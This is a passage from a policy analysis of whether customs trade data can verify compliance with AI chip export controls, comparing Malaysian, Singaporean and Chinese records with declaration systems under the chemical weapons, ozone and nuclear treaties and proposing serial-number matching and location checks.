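China's unpublished limits may themselves be covert discrimination against American suppliers. By Mills's figures, Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41%. That fits a policy of protecting domestic companies, but American controls also kept Nvidia's best chips out of China over those years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of Nvidia's loss was due to Beijing.

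### Malaysia and Singapore

Officials in transit countries could enforce the controls selectively by destination, for example by stopping chips bound for China and ignoring those bound for Russia. They could also discriminate by owner, investigating Chinese-owned dealers more readily than local ones. US pressure might lead to either, because BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, and officials may concentrate on the shipments the US government cares about most.

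The seizures Malaysia has announced are too few to test whether enforcement is selective. Officials link five in 2026 to one suspected network, and they would not disclose where the October shipment was going. Suppose all five were bound for China, and that 60% of all illegal shipments through Malaysia go there. Officers who picked shipments without regard to destination would still seize five China-bound shipments out of five about 8% of the time (0.6^5 = 0.078). This calculation assumes the seizures are independent, and the probability would be higher if one network sent all five.

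Most of Singapore's known cases concern false statements to suppliers or customs, so they depend on whether someone lied and whether the police can prove it. Grunewald writes that the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official partners in Southeast Asia, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. But the police found too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the company's declarations. The different outcomes could reflect favouritism or simply differences in the evidence.

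The governments of Malaysia and Singapore hold better data. Malaysia has permit applications and the forms companies must file before sending chips abroad, and Singapore has customs declarations. Combined with inspection records and company registers, these could show whether officers inspect a larger share of shipments to some countries than to others, or refuse permits more often when a firm's owners are of a particular nationality.

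### What a fair test would need

Neither Bonnet and colleagues nor Hayakawa set out to test for covert discrimination in the enforcement of chip controls, and neither has shown it. The licence records and press investigations give reasonable grounds for suspicion about particular decisions, but they do not establish discrimination because they do not show how officials treated comparable applicants.

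A fair test would compare officials' decisions rather than shipments, which also depend on Chinese policy and on what companies choose to sell. For licences, it would need every application, including those refused or left pending, with the chip, the quantity, the buyer's owners, the intended use and the dates. Researchers could then match applications that differ mainly in the buyer's country or the supplier. They should set the matching rules before seeing the decisions, because it is easy to find some pair of applications that officials treated differently.

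Researchers should count each application once, however many chips it covers. Tencent's 150,000 chips may reflect one decision or a few, so the 879,868 approved chips are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate approvals would be. If officials approved 50% of one group's applications and 35% of another's, researchers would need about 170 comparable applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies buy AI chips on this scale, so it could take years to collect that many applications.

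Testing for selective prosecution or inspection requires a similar comparison, ideally with some inspections chosen at random. Even a clear difference in treatment would not establish the motive. Written instructions to hurry one company's applications or drop another's case would be better evidence of motive than any pattern in the decisions, and a congressional committee or a court is more likely to obtain them than an economist is.

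## Treaties that already compare members' trade declarations

Under a few treaties, members declare their trade in certain controlled goods to an international body. Its staff can compare what exporters and importers declared, and the body can ask the governments involved to explain a mirror gap. Researchers who find such a gap cannot make either government explain it.

### Chemical weapons: seven in ten transfers don't match

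The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. By the end of March, each member declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it traded with each other country in the previous year.

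OPCW staff then compare the exporter's annual total with the importer's and record a discrepancy if the two differ by more than a threshold. The threshold ranges from 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemical to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

In its report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 567 discrepancies among the 807 transfers above the threshold in 2023. The rate has hardly changed since 2017, going by the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) and the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022):

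| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Discrepancies | Share | Members involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Many discrepancies have mundane causes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Some read "1,500 tonnes" as 1.5 tonnes because their country uses a comma as the decimal point. Others declare the full weight of a mixture when only part of it is a controlled chemical.

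Some discrepancies come from national rules. Suppose three companies export 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7 tonnes of a chemical with a one-tonne threshold. A government that applies the threshold to each company declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importing government correctly declares 2.6. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January cause a discrepancy in both years. Exporters also sometimes name as the destination a country that the chemical only passed through, and governments may not know what enters their free ports.

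According to the WTO, members had no common understanding of "import" and "export" until 2008, when they adopted definitions for their trade declarations.

The OPCW sends each government a letter listing its discrepancies. Officials check their records, choose a cause from a menu and send back a form, which can also amend the original declaration. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter declares 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the importer declares 20. The exporter then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical, mislabelled. That reduces the difference to 15 tonnes, which is under the 30-tonne threshold, so the case is closed although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes. A smuggler could divert up to 30 tonnes a year between two countries without creating a discrepancy.

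A government may also reply that it found no error in its figure. If its partner does the same, the discrepancy remains. The annual reports give the number of discrepancies, but not how many were later resolved or whether any involved diversion.

With so many honest mismatches, a discrepancy is very weak evidence of diversion. Suppose smugglers divert chemicals from 1% of transfers, and that this always causes a discrepancy. If 70% of honest transfers cause one too, then:

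share of discrepancies due to diversion = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.70) = 1.4%

If only 5% of honest transfers caused a discrepancy, the share would be 17%. Record-keeping that good would make the comparison about twelve times as informative, even if it caught no more smugglers.

More specific customs codes do not seem to have been enough to reduce discrepancies. The 33 most traded chemicals on the schedules got their own six-digit HS codes in January 2017, and the OPCW planned codes for 15 more from 2022. The share of transfers with discrepancies was about as high in 2023 as in 2017. The codes may have helped customs officers recognise the chemicals, but they can't correct a wrong unit or a late declaration. Of the 102 members that submitted declarations for 2023, 26 missed the deadline.

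Comparing declarations works far better for Schedule 1 transfers. Governments give notice of each transfer and also declare it at the end of the year. Both sides notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and the exporter missed the other one. The comparison with other schedules is a little unfair because Schedule 1 transfers are few and tiny. All six in 2017 came to less than a third of a gram. But matching single shipments avoids most of the problems of adding up a year's trade.

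The OPCW also carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024. The inspections cover declared plants, and a company that only trades chemicals is not a declarable facility. The equivalent for AI chips would be to inspect data centres but not chip resellers.

### Ozone-depleting gases: five cases out of 1,107

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, such as the refrigerants known as CFCs. A 2016 amendment added limits on HFCs, which replaced many of them and are powerful greenhouse gases. The limits apply to each country's consumption:

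consumption = production + imports − exports

If one country ships 100 tonnes to another, the exporter's consumption falls by 100 tonnes and the importer's should rise by the same amount. If the importer never records the shipment, world consumption appears 100 tonnes lower than it was. A mismatch therefore affects whether countries appear to comply with the treaty.

Members report their totals each year to the treaty's office, the Ozone Secretariat. Exporters name their trading partners more fully than importers do, because the treaty's members asked exporters for this information years earlier. For 2024, according to the Secretariat, 44 of the 52 exporting members named at least some destinations, covering 99% of exports by weight, while only 96 of the 167 importing members named any sources. The figures for 2023 were similar, and the Secretariat puts the share of imports with a named source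 at 82%.

An analyst can still add up everything exporters sent to a country and compare the total with that country's total imports. But if the importer has not named its sources, a difference between the totals does not show which supplier's figures to question.

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12*, members list explanations for such differences, including shipments in transit over the new year, incomplete data, illegal trade and breaches of national law without criminal intent.

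In 2008, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances in Asia and the Pacific was "much larger" than governments had realised. It had compared official import and export figures and could not account for more than half of the region's trade in these substances (Adraneda 2008). This gap gave customs officers good reason to look harder, but it does not show that smugglers handled half of the trade. The OPCW finds mismatches in an even larger share of transfers, often for clerical reasons.

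The European Union can compare customs data with a second record, because companies must report their HFC imports to a register. According to trade data cited in *Illegal Trade*, an article in a trade publication, companies imported HFCs equivalent to 119 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018 but reported only 111.8 million, a gap of 7.2 million tonnes, or 6% of the total. The gap excludes any gases that smugglers hid from customs, since those appear in neither record.

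Even this small gap is hard to interpret. UNEP's *International special issue 2019-20* points out that customs declarations give the weight of the gas, while the EU's quotas are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of the refrigerant R-404A counts as 3,922 tonnes and a tonne of HFC-134a as 1,430, so an analyst who mistakes one for the other will be wrong by a factor of 2.7. The missing 7.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent could be about 1,800 tonnes of R-404A or 5,000 tonnes of HFC-134a. UNEP adds that nobody was required to check the register against customs data, although the number of companies reporting to it had grown by a third in a year.

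The 2022 edition of the Harmonized System gave the most common HFCs their own customs codes. Most had previously shared a single code.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026) provides the best evidence on how useful these comparisons are. It covers 1,107 cases that governments had reported by April 2026, and the detection method is clear in roughly 710 of them. Of these, officers found 253 through random checks, 188 by inspecting documents and 157 by inspecting shipments. Tip-offs and other intelligence led to 25, and analysing data for discrepancies led to five, or 0.7%.

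That figure probably understates the value of trade data. If an analyst's finding leads an officer to open a container, the government may report the case as a physical inspection. Reporting is also voluntary, and 11 countries account for more than 80% of the cases. But the gas is usually gone by the time anyone can compare annual totals, whereas an officer at the port can still seize it. Authorities seized or confiscated goods in about 636 of the cases.

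Licensing allows governments to compare records before the goods leave. Members must license imports and exports, and under a voluntary scheme called informal prior informed consent (iPIC), an exporting government can check with the importing one whether it wants a shipment. UNEP OzonAction, which runs iPIC, says 112 countries and the EU use it. Governments credited iPIC with detecting only one of the 1,107 cases, though a shipment that officials refuse to license may never become a case.

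Trade declarations also failed to reveal the treaty's most serious known violation of recent years. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Air samples suggested a source in east Asia, and investigators traced the emissions to illegal production. Customs records don't cover gas made and sold within one country, or AI chips transferred within Malaysia, and air sampling can't detect the chips.

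### Nuclear equipment: exporters report and importers confirm

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors measure it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the original system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections.

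In response, the IAEA's members approved a stronger agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to sign. Governments that join must report exports of listed equipment and materials, such as centrifuge parts and very pure graphite, every quarter. They state what was exported, the quantity, the date, and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it. Importing governments don't report routinely, but they must confirm a particular shipment if the IAEA asks.

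Reports to the IAEA include the intended site, which ordinary export declarations do not, so inspectors know where to look. The IAEA keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often exporters and importers disagree.

The export list leaves out many goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium. Analysts at the IAEA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have used published trade statistics to look for these goods. They work out which HS codes could contain them, then look for trade that a country's declared nuclear programme doesn't explain. A surge under one of these broad codes is only a lead, which analysts can compare with satellite images, procurement records and the country's own declarations. The IAEA can then ask the government about it.

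According to Baker, the system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failures, though it has also faced few known attempts at serious violations. Because the system also relies on on-site inspections and tips from national intelligence agencies, this record cannot show how much the trade data contributed.

### North Korea and a one-letter error

UN sanctions ban most trade with North Korea. A Security Council resolution of December 2017 defines some of the banned goods by HS chapter, including industrial machinery in chapters 84 and 85, which also cover computers and chips. The ban is so broad that almost any recorded sale is worth questioning, so an analyst does not have to separate banned goods from permitted ones that share a code.

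North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so the Panel of Experts that monitored the UN sanctions on it from 2009 used figures from North Korea's trading partners. The Panel wrote to governments whose records showed banned trade, and some replied that the goods had gone to South Korea. The two countries are easy to confuse in trade records because their official names differ by two words and their standard country codes, KP and KR, by one letter.

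South Korea trades so much that even a tiny error rate can create an apparent violation. If a country exports $10 billion of goods to South Korea and its exporters mistakenly enter North Korea's code for 0.01% of them, its statistics will show $1 million of exports to North Korea. South Korea's import records can reveal the mistake if they include a matching shipment that is missing from the other country's recorded exports to South Korea.

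The Panel could question governments but could not force them to answer. It also needed regular renewal by the Security Council, and its mandate ended in April 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal in March. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

### How AI chips compare

Controlled chemicals are much easier to fit into the Harmonized System than AI chips. The OPCW began its project on codes for these chemicals in 2010, and the first codes took effect in 2017. The delay did little harm because a chemical's formula does not change, but chips and the rules on them change quickly. The 2028 edition of the system is already settled, so a code for AI chips proposed now would probably not take effect until about 2033.

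China has no duty to report its chip imports to anyone enforcing the American controls. It publishes import statistics for its own reasons and could make them less detailed. It also has no reason to stop chips at its border for the United States. Most reported smuggling of ozone-depleting gases has been caught at the destination, where the importing country reported 753 of the 1,107 cases as illegal imports. Exporting countries reported 73 as illegal exports, and another 41 involved goods in transit. Because China won't be checking for smuggled chips, nearly all detection under the chip controls has to happen at export or in transit.

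No international body can ask the exporting and importing governments about a mismatch in their chip trade records, and BIS is unlikely to get much help from Beijing. The monthly reports that BIS now requires on some sales to American-owned buyers resemble the Additional Protocol's export reports, but they go only to the US government, and the importing country has no duty to confirm them.

Any wider arrangement would probably require confidentiality. More than three-quarters of the pages that members sent the OPCW in 2018 were classified. The OPCW gives every discrepancy a reference number so that two governments can discuss it without naming the chemical or the countries. Chipmakers would want similar protection for their customer lists, which would prevent outside researchers from repeating the comparison.

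AI servers are easier to track than chemicals because each has a serial number, like the ones Gigabyte traced to its Malaysian customer. If exporters and importers both declared these numbers, officials could match individual machines, much as the OPCW matches individual Schedule 1 transfers. Errors over units, product codes or shipments that cross the new year would then matter far less. There would be more items to match, since Megaspeed's reported imports alone would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, but a computer can match that many numbers in seconds. If a dealer smuggled a server out and the buyer declared it truthfully, its serial number would appear in the import records but not in the export records.

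## Can trade data verify compliance with chip controls?

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. That is a demanding standard, and a suspicious mirror gap can fall far short of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the American rules assume officials can detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves give officials any way of doing so. The case for using trade data to fill this hole has six premises:

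1. Anyone who wants controlled computing power has to bring chips across a border as goods.
2. At least one customs office records the crossing.
3. An analyst can recognise the goods in the record as AI hardware.
4. A violator cannot falsify the records of both countries.
5. Violations are large enough to stand out from ordinary errors.
6. The figures arrive in time to act on, and governments keep publishing them.

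If all of these hold, serious violations will show up in the data, and a country whose data look normal has probably complied.

### Computing power that crosses no border

A Chinese company that rents H100s in Johor gets the computing power without importing anything. BIS (2026) announced its November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls.

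Malaysia's data centres can only rent out chips that have reached Johor, so the country's imports put an upper limit on what they can rent out, but a very loose one. The new rule applies above roughly 95 H100 servers' worth of computing power, or about $38 million of hardware at $400,000 a server. That is 1.4% of Malaysia's record monthly imports from Taiwan. The import figures also don't show who rents the computing power.

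The violation can also begin long after the import. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers later re-exports and in-country transfers, including those that switch servers from permitted uses to serving Chinese customers above the threshold. The last customs entry for those servers could be a year old and accurate.

Chips made in China for Chinese buyers don't cross a border either, but some of these sales may still break US rules. BIS warned in May 2025 that advanced Chinese AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, were probably designed or made in violation of US export controls, and that selling, buying or using them without authorisation may also be a violation. Domestic production would matter even more under an agreement that capped each country's total computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local manufacture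 and the use of older chips as ways to evade customs analysis.

Data on trade in chipmaking inputs could partly make up for this. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A country that depends on these suppliers can't greatly expand production without importing from them. But machine imports show roughly how many chips a factory could make, and it may make far fewer.

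### Goods that customs misses or cannot recognise

The strongest argument for using trade data is probably that Chinese customs may record a server that left Malaysia undeclared. The $3.2 billion gap between the two countries' figures is consistent with such shipments.

But no record exists if the buyer hides the server too, and customs never records a sale within Malaysia.

When a trade record exists, analysts can often use the average price to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. But the price doesn't show whether the chips were licensed or smuggled, and since December 2025 an H200 in China can be either. To estimate smuggling, analysts who have identified H200 shipments therefore also have to subtract the licensed deliveries.

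If all of the roughly 40,000 H200s that had entered mainland China by early November 2026 were licensed and came in eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, they would account for $2 billion of imports. A 20% error in the count could then hide $400 million of smuggling or make that amount of legal imports look like smuggling. BIS would need delivery records as well as its own licences to get the count right.

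### Two customs offices, one set of papers

A dealer who controls both the exporting and importing companies can avoid a mirror gap by having both declare, say, $10 million of AI servers as power supplies.

Declaring the chips as power supplies in both countries takes more work than deceiving one customs office, because the dealer needs a cooperative buyer and probably freight agents who don't ask questions. The matching declarations would leave no mirror gap, but an analyst who looks at prices might still notice that the supposed power supplies were far too expensive per kilogram.

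Some smuggling schemes don't need a false customs record for the first leg of the journey. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips over mobile networks, describes the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. American export and Malaysian import records for such a shipment could match, because the false statement is about what happens to the servers afterwards.

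Smugglers can also change their methods once they learn how analysts find them. If they know that researchers compare Malaysia's exports with China's imports from Malaysia, they can have buyers declare Taiwanese-built servers as Taiwanese. That origin is correct, and declaring it removes the servers from the comparison.

Analysts could respond by comparing China's total server imports with the server exports to China that all other countries report. The smuggled servers would still show up as excess imports, but so would lawful sales through Hong Kong and every other innocent discrepancy in China's server trade.

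### How large a violation has to be

Suppose the log gap for servers on a typical route varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3, and analysts investigate any rise of more than two standard deviations. The threshold is then a rise of 0.6 in the log gap, or an 82% rise in the ratio of imports to exports (e^0.6 = 1.82).

On a route with $2 billion of honest trade, smugglers could then move about $1.6 billion a year, or around 33,000 H100s, before anyone investigated. On a route with $100 million of honest trade, the limit would be $82 million. The standard deviation is an assumption, but in general smugglers can hide more on busier routes.

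A cluster of 10,000 H100s, worth about $500 million in servers, would go unnoticed on the larger route but be obvious on the smaller one. Comparing trade in servers with trade in similar unrestricted goods could remove some of the noise. If this cut the standard deviation to 0.1, the detection limit on the $2 billion route would drop to about $440 million, just low enough to detect the cluster. Smugglers could respond by splitting the servers among several routes.

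### Late figures and figures that stop

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before a country has gained any meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. Monthly trade totals can be fairly quick by that standard, but one month's figures are noisy, and waiting for more months of data to reduce the noise removes the advantage of speed.

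Criminal investigations are slower still. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over alleged chip exports that began in October 2022. According to *5G CATS*, investigators in such cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later.

Governments can also stop publishing trade data, as Russia did with its detailed statistics in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Researchers continued to track Russia's trade using export figures from China, Turkey and other suppliers, and individual Russian customs entries obtained elsewhere. The export figures worked well because sellers in China and Turkey mostly had no reason to hide their sales.

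For AI chips, the importer's records are usually more informative than the exporter's. If China stopped publishing its server imports, outsiders would see only Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports for 2024–25, which look unremarkable. China would only need to withhold data for a few product codes. Doing so might look suspicious, but it would not reveal how many servers had arrived.

A treaty could forbid members from withholding trade statistics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would bar members from deliberately concealing things from each other's "national technical means", which it describes as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. It is unclear whether withholding trade statistics would count as concealment, so a drafter who wanted to rely on the statistics would have to state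 that it does.

### Twenty-six alarms on 200 routes

Even where all six premises hold well enough for a test to work, most of its alarms may be false. Take 200 trade routes, of which 10 carry serious diversion. Suppose that a test based on mirror gaps catches 70% of the diverted routes and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones:

true alarms = 0.70 × 10 = 7

false alarms = 0.10 × 190 = 19

Only 7 of the 26 flagged routes, or 27%, carry serious diversion. The test is still useful, since a flagged route is more than five times as likely to carry serious diversion as a route picked at random. Most flags are false because routes without serious diversion far outnumber those with it.

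Applying a second test with the same error rates to the 26 flagged routes would leave 0.70 × 7 = 4.9 true alarms and 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 false ones, so about 72% of the remaining alarms would be true. However, the two tests together would miss about half of the diverted routes.

This calculation requires the tests' errors to be independent, but those of mirror gaps and unit values are not, because both measures depend on the declared value. If a Malaysian exporter sells ten servers for $4 million and a Chinese clerk enters $40 million, the error creates a $36 million mirror gap and a unit value of $4 million per server. An honest middleman in Hong Kong who adds a large margin would also raise both figures. If a smuggler gives both customs offices the same false value and quantity, both tests may miss the fraud.

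Suppose half of the first test's false alarms also set off the second, and that the second catches only one of the three diverted routes that the first missed. Each test on its own still has the same error rates as before:

| | Diverted routes flagged | Honest routes flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 4.9 | 1.9 | 72% |
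| Two tests that share errors, both positive | 6 | 9.5 | 39% |

The second test now adds much less. Measuring the mirror gap in servers instead of dollars would remove the errors that come from prices, but a wrong product code could still distort both tests. Evidence from outside customs, such as a data centre's electricity supply or a manufacturer's sales records, is more likely to be independent.

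### What a clean result is worth

Of the 174 routes that pass the first test, 3 have serious diversion, so a clean result lowers the chance of serious diversion from 5% to 1.7%. The chance is low mainly because serious diversion is rare to begin with.

For a country that investigators already suspect, the same result means much less. If they think there is an even chance of diversion, then:

chance after a clean result = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

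A one-in-four chance of serious diversion is far too high to count as verified compliance. A second clean result would lower that chance to 10% if the tests were independent, but would lower it less if both tests missed the same kinds of diversion.

The test can't show that the whole world is complying either. Even if nobody smuggled anything, it would falsely flag about 20 of 200 routes. A clean result would also cover only the kind of violation the test can detect, and it can't detect the use of rented computing power.

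### Leads, totals and proof

The error rates in the example are good for finding leads. Investigators who check the 26 flagged routes, 13% of the total, can find up to 7 of the 10 diverted routes, whereas 26 routes chosen at random would contain 1.3 on average. A false alarm leads to an audit and some annoyance, so the test only has to rank routes better than chance.

Estimating total leakage is harder, because the analyst needs to know the error rates and not just tolerate them. If D is the number of diverted routes, the expected number of alarms is:

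alarms = 0.70 × D + 0.10 × (200 − D)

With 26 alarms, D is 10, which is correct. But if the analyst wrongly assumes a false alarm rate of 8%, the same 26 alarms imply 16 diverted routes, and at 12% they imply only 3. Nobody has measured these rates for chip smuggling. Doing so would require auditors to determine whether chips were diverted on a sample of routes, and the known criminal cases are not a random sample.

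Records other than trade data can at least put a rough ceiling on the number of AI chips with unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these 3.4 million too, which would leave around a million. This ceiling doesn't include chips that known owners may have secretly passed on.

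Proving compliance is the most demanding use of trade data, and the data can't do it on their own because they can't rule out violations that leave no customs record. They also usually can't prove that a particular company broke the rules, though a search for proof may well start from a mirror gap.

### Customs data in proposals for AI agreements

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor the most advanced AI development. Most of these agreements would depend on knowing where the chips are. Wasil and colleagues list customs data as one of ten ways to verify such an agreement. They class it as a national technical means, a method a government can use without the suspected country's permission.

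They propose looking for a sudden surge in chip imports to a region of concern, "far exceeding the known requirements of declared facilities", which they write would indicate non-compliance. That claim is too strong, since importers may be stockpiling before a new rule or buying for a data centre that isn't finished yet. But comparing imports with declared facilities is better than looking for surges alone, because it would account for a boom like Malaysia's if its data centres had declared their needs.

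Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern as a precedent. Under this programme, the US State Department checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. It checks individual transactions with named buyers, so its success is only weak evidence that analysing import surges would work. Wasil and colleagues also suggest comparing customs information with financial records, which would be a more independent second test than unit values.

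*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system with six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper lists further methods as supplements because these are "highly limited in scope" or "clearly circumventable". The supplements include satellite images, financial audits and documents from data centre suppliers, but not customs data.

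Baker and colleagues' closest equivalent is a chain-of-custody check, in which inspectors verify the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Customs data would fit among the supplementary methods. Baker and colleagues argue that even a method that violators can evade is useful if evading it exposes them to a better one. A smuggler who needs false declarations in two countries, for example, has to involve brokers and freight agents, any of whom might report the smuggling.

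Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include detecting illegal chip trade: the one by Wasil and colleagues and the draft treaty on superintelligence. A registry makes sense for an agreement whose members cooperate, because a complete one would give them more information than customs totals. Trade data are most valuable when there is no such agreement, or when members suspect that someone has left chips off the registry.

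### Inspections, return requests and signal delays

Avellar and Grunewald rate methods that governments or companies could put in place within about a year. Their document check does not use trade statistics. An auditor picks a sample of chips and follows each one through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records to its final site. They rate this low, which means that a moderately resourced violator acting alone could defeat it:

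| Method | Rating | How a violator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents for a sample of chips | Low | Forge papers or hide behind shell companies |
| Inspecting data centres in person | High | Show the inspectors dummy servers |
| Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips | High | Send a replica, or move the serial number to another chip |
| Measuring signal delays from the chip | High | Fake the delays or take over a reference server |

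The ratings are judgements, not test results. The low rating applies only partly to trade statistics. Traders can falsify customs declarations, but an exporter doesn't control what the importing country records. Unlike an auditor with a chip's paperwork, though, a researcher with national totals doesn't know which company to question.

Inspectors can check whether chips are at a site, which trade data cannot show. But they need a list of the chips that should be there, which customs entries can help to compile. Inspections are also expensive and not foolproof. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case staged non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. The draft treaty on superintelligence would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, and each would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council. Trade data could help inspectors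 choose which sites to inspect, but a mirror gap alone might not persuade the whole council.

Satellites can find some undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. A site with 1,000 H100s is harder to identify because it can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

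Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests, which would give an owner 24–48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office for inspection. If the chip had gone to China, the owner would struggle to get it back in time.

Delay-based location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip over fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds.

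Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location verification would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the reference servers. The upper figure is about the price of 31 AI servers. Nvidia is developing a version, and in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips.

The method requires chips to be running and connected, so it doesn't work while they are in transit or in a warehouse. Trade data complement it by covering that part of the journey.

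### Cheap ways to improve the data

Governments could give AI servers their own product code. A worldwide six-digit code is years away, but Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore could each subdivide their existing codes sooner. They would need to agree on a definition, or the codes would create new mirror gaps. A definition such as "servers containing AI accelerators" would probably last longer than one based on a performance threshold, which BIS may rewrite.

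In the example with 200 routes, suppose that a dedicated code halved the false alarm rate to 5%. The number of false alarms would fall from 19 to 9.5, and the share of alarms that are true would rise from 27% to 42%. But a dedicated code would not stop traders from deliberately using the wrong one, and new codes for controlled chemicals don't seem to have reduced mismatches under the chemical weapons treaty.

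Serial numbers would help more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a unique ID for every leading chip, along with a registry, as the first phase of an international agreement. Customs agencies could start with a smaller step by requiring exporters to list server serial numbers on each declaration. Officers in Kuala Lumpur could then check a departing server against the manufacturer's sales list without China's help.

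A smuggler might copy the serial number of a scrapped server. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore proposes that officials verify the disposal of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete. Officers could also switch on a few servers and verify the chips' identities using their secret keys, which are much harder to copy than a sticker.

Customs offices could then match individual shipments confidentially. Suppose Taiwan lists 1,000 servers sent to Malaysia and Malaysia lists 940 received. The two offices need to discuss only the 60 that don't match, some of which will be late arrivals or typing errors. To protect customer lists, each office could scramble its serial numbers with the same secret formula and compare only the results. Serial numbers follow patterns, so an office that knew the formula could guess at the other's list. Having a neutral body run the comparison would be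 safer.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes that governments share information about refused licences and suspicious requests. A buyer who failed to get chips from one country would then find it harder to get them from another.

This kind of matching doesn't depend on published statistics, so a halt in publication like Russia's would not end it as long as the offices kept cooperating. It would reveal servers that disappeared between Taiwan and Malaysia, or between Singapore and Malaysia, but it would not cover the leg into China.

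The arrangement could still start without China. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI whose gaps governments can close quickly if the political will arises. Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore already collect most of the records a first version would need.
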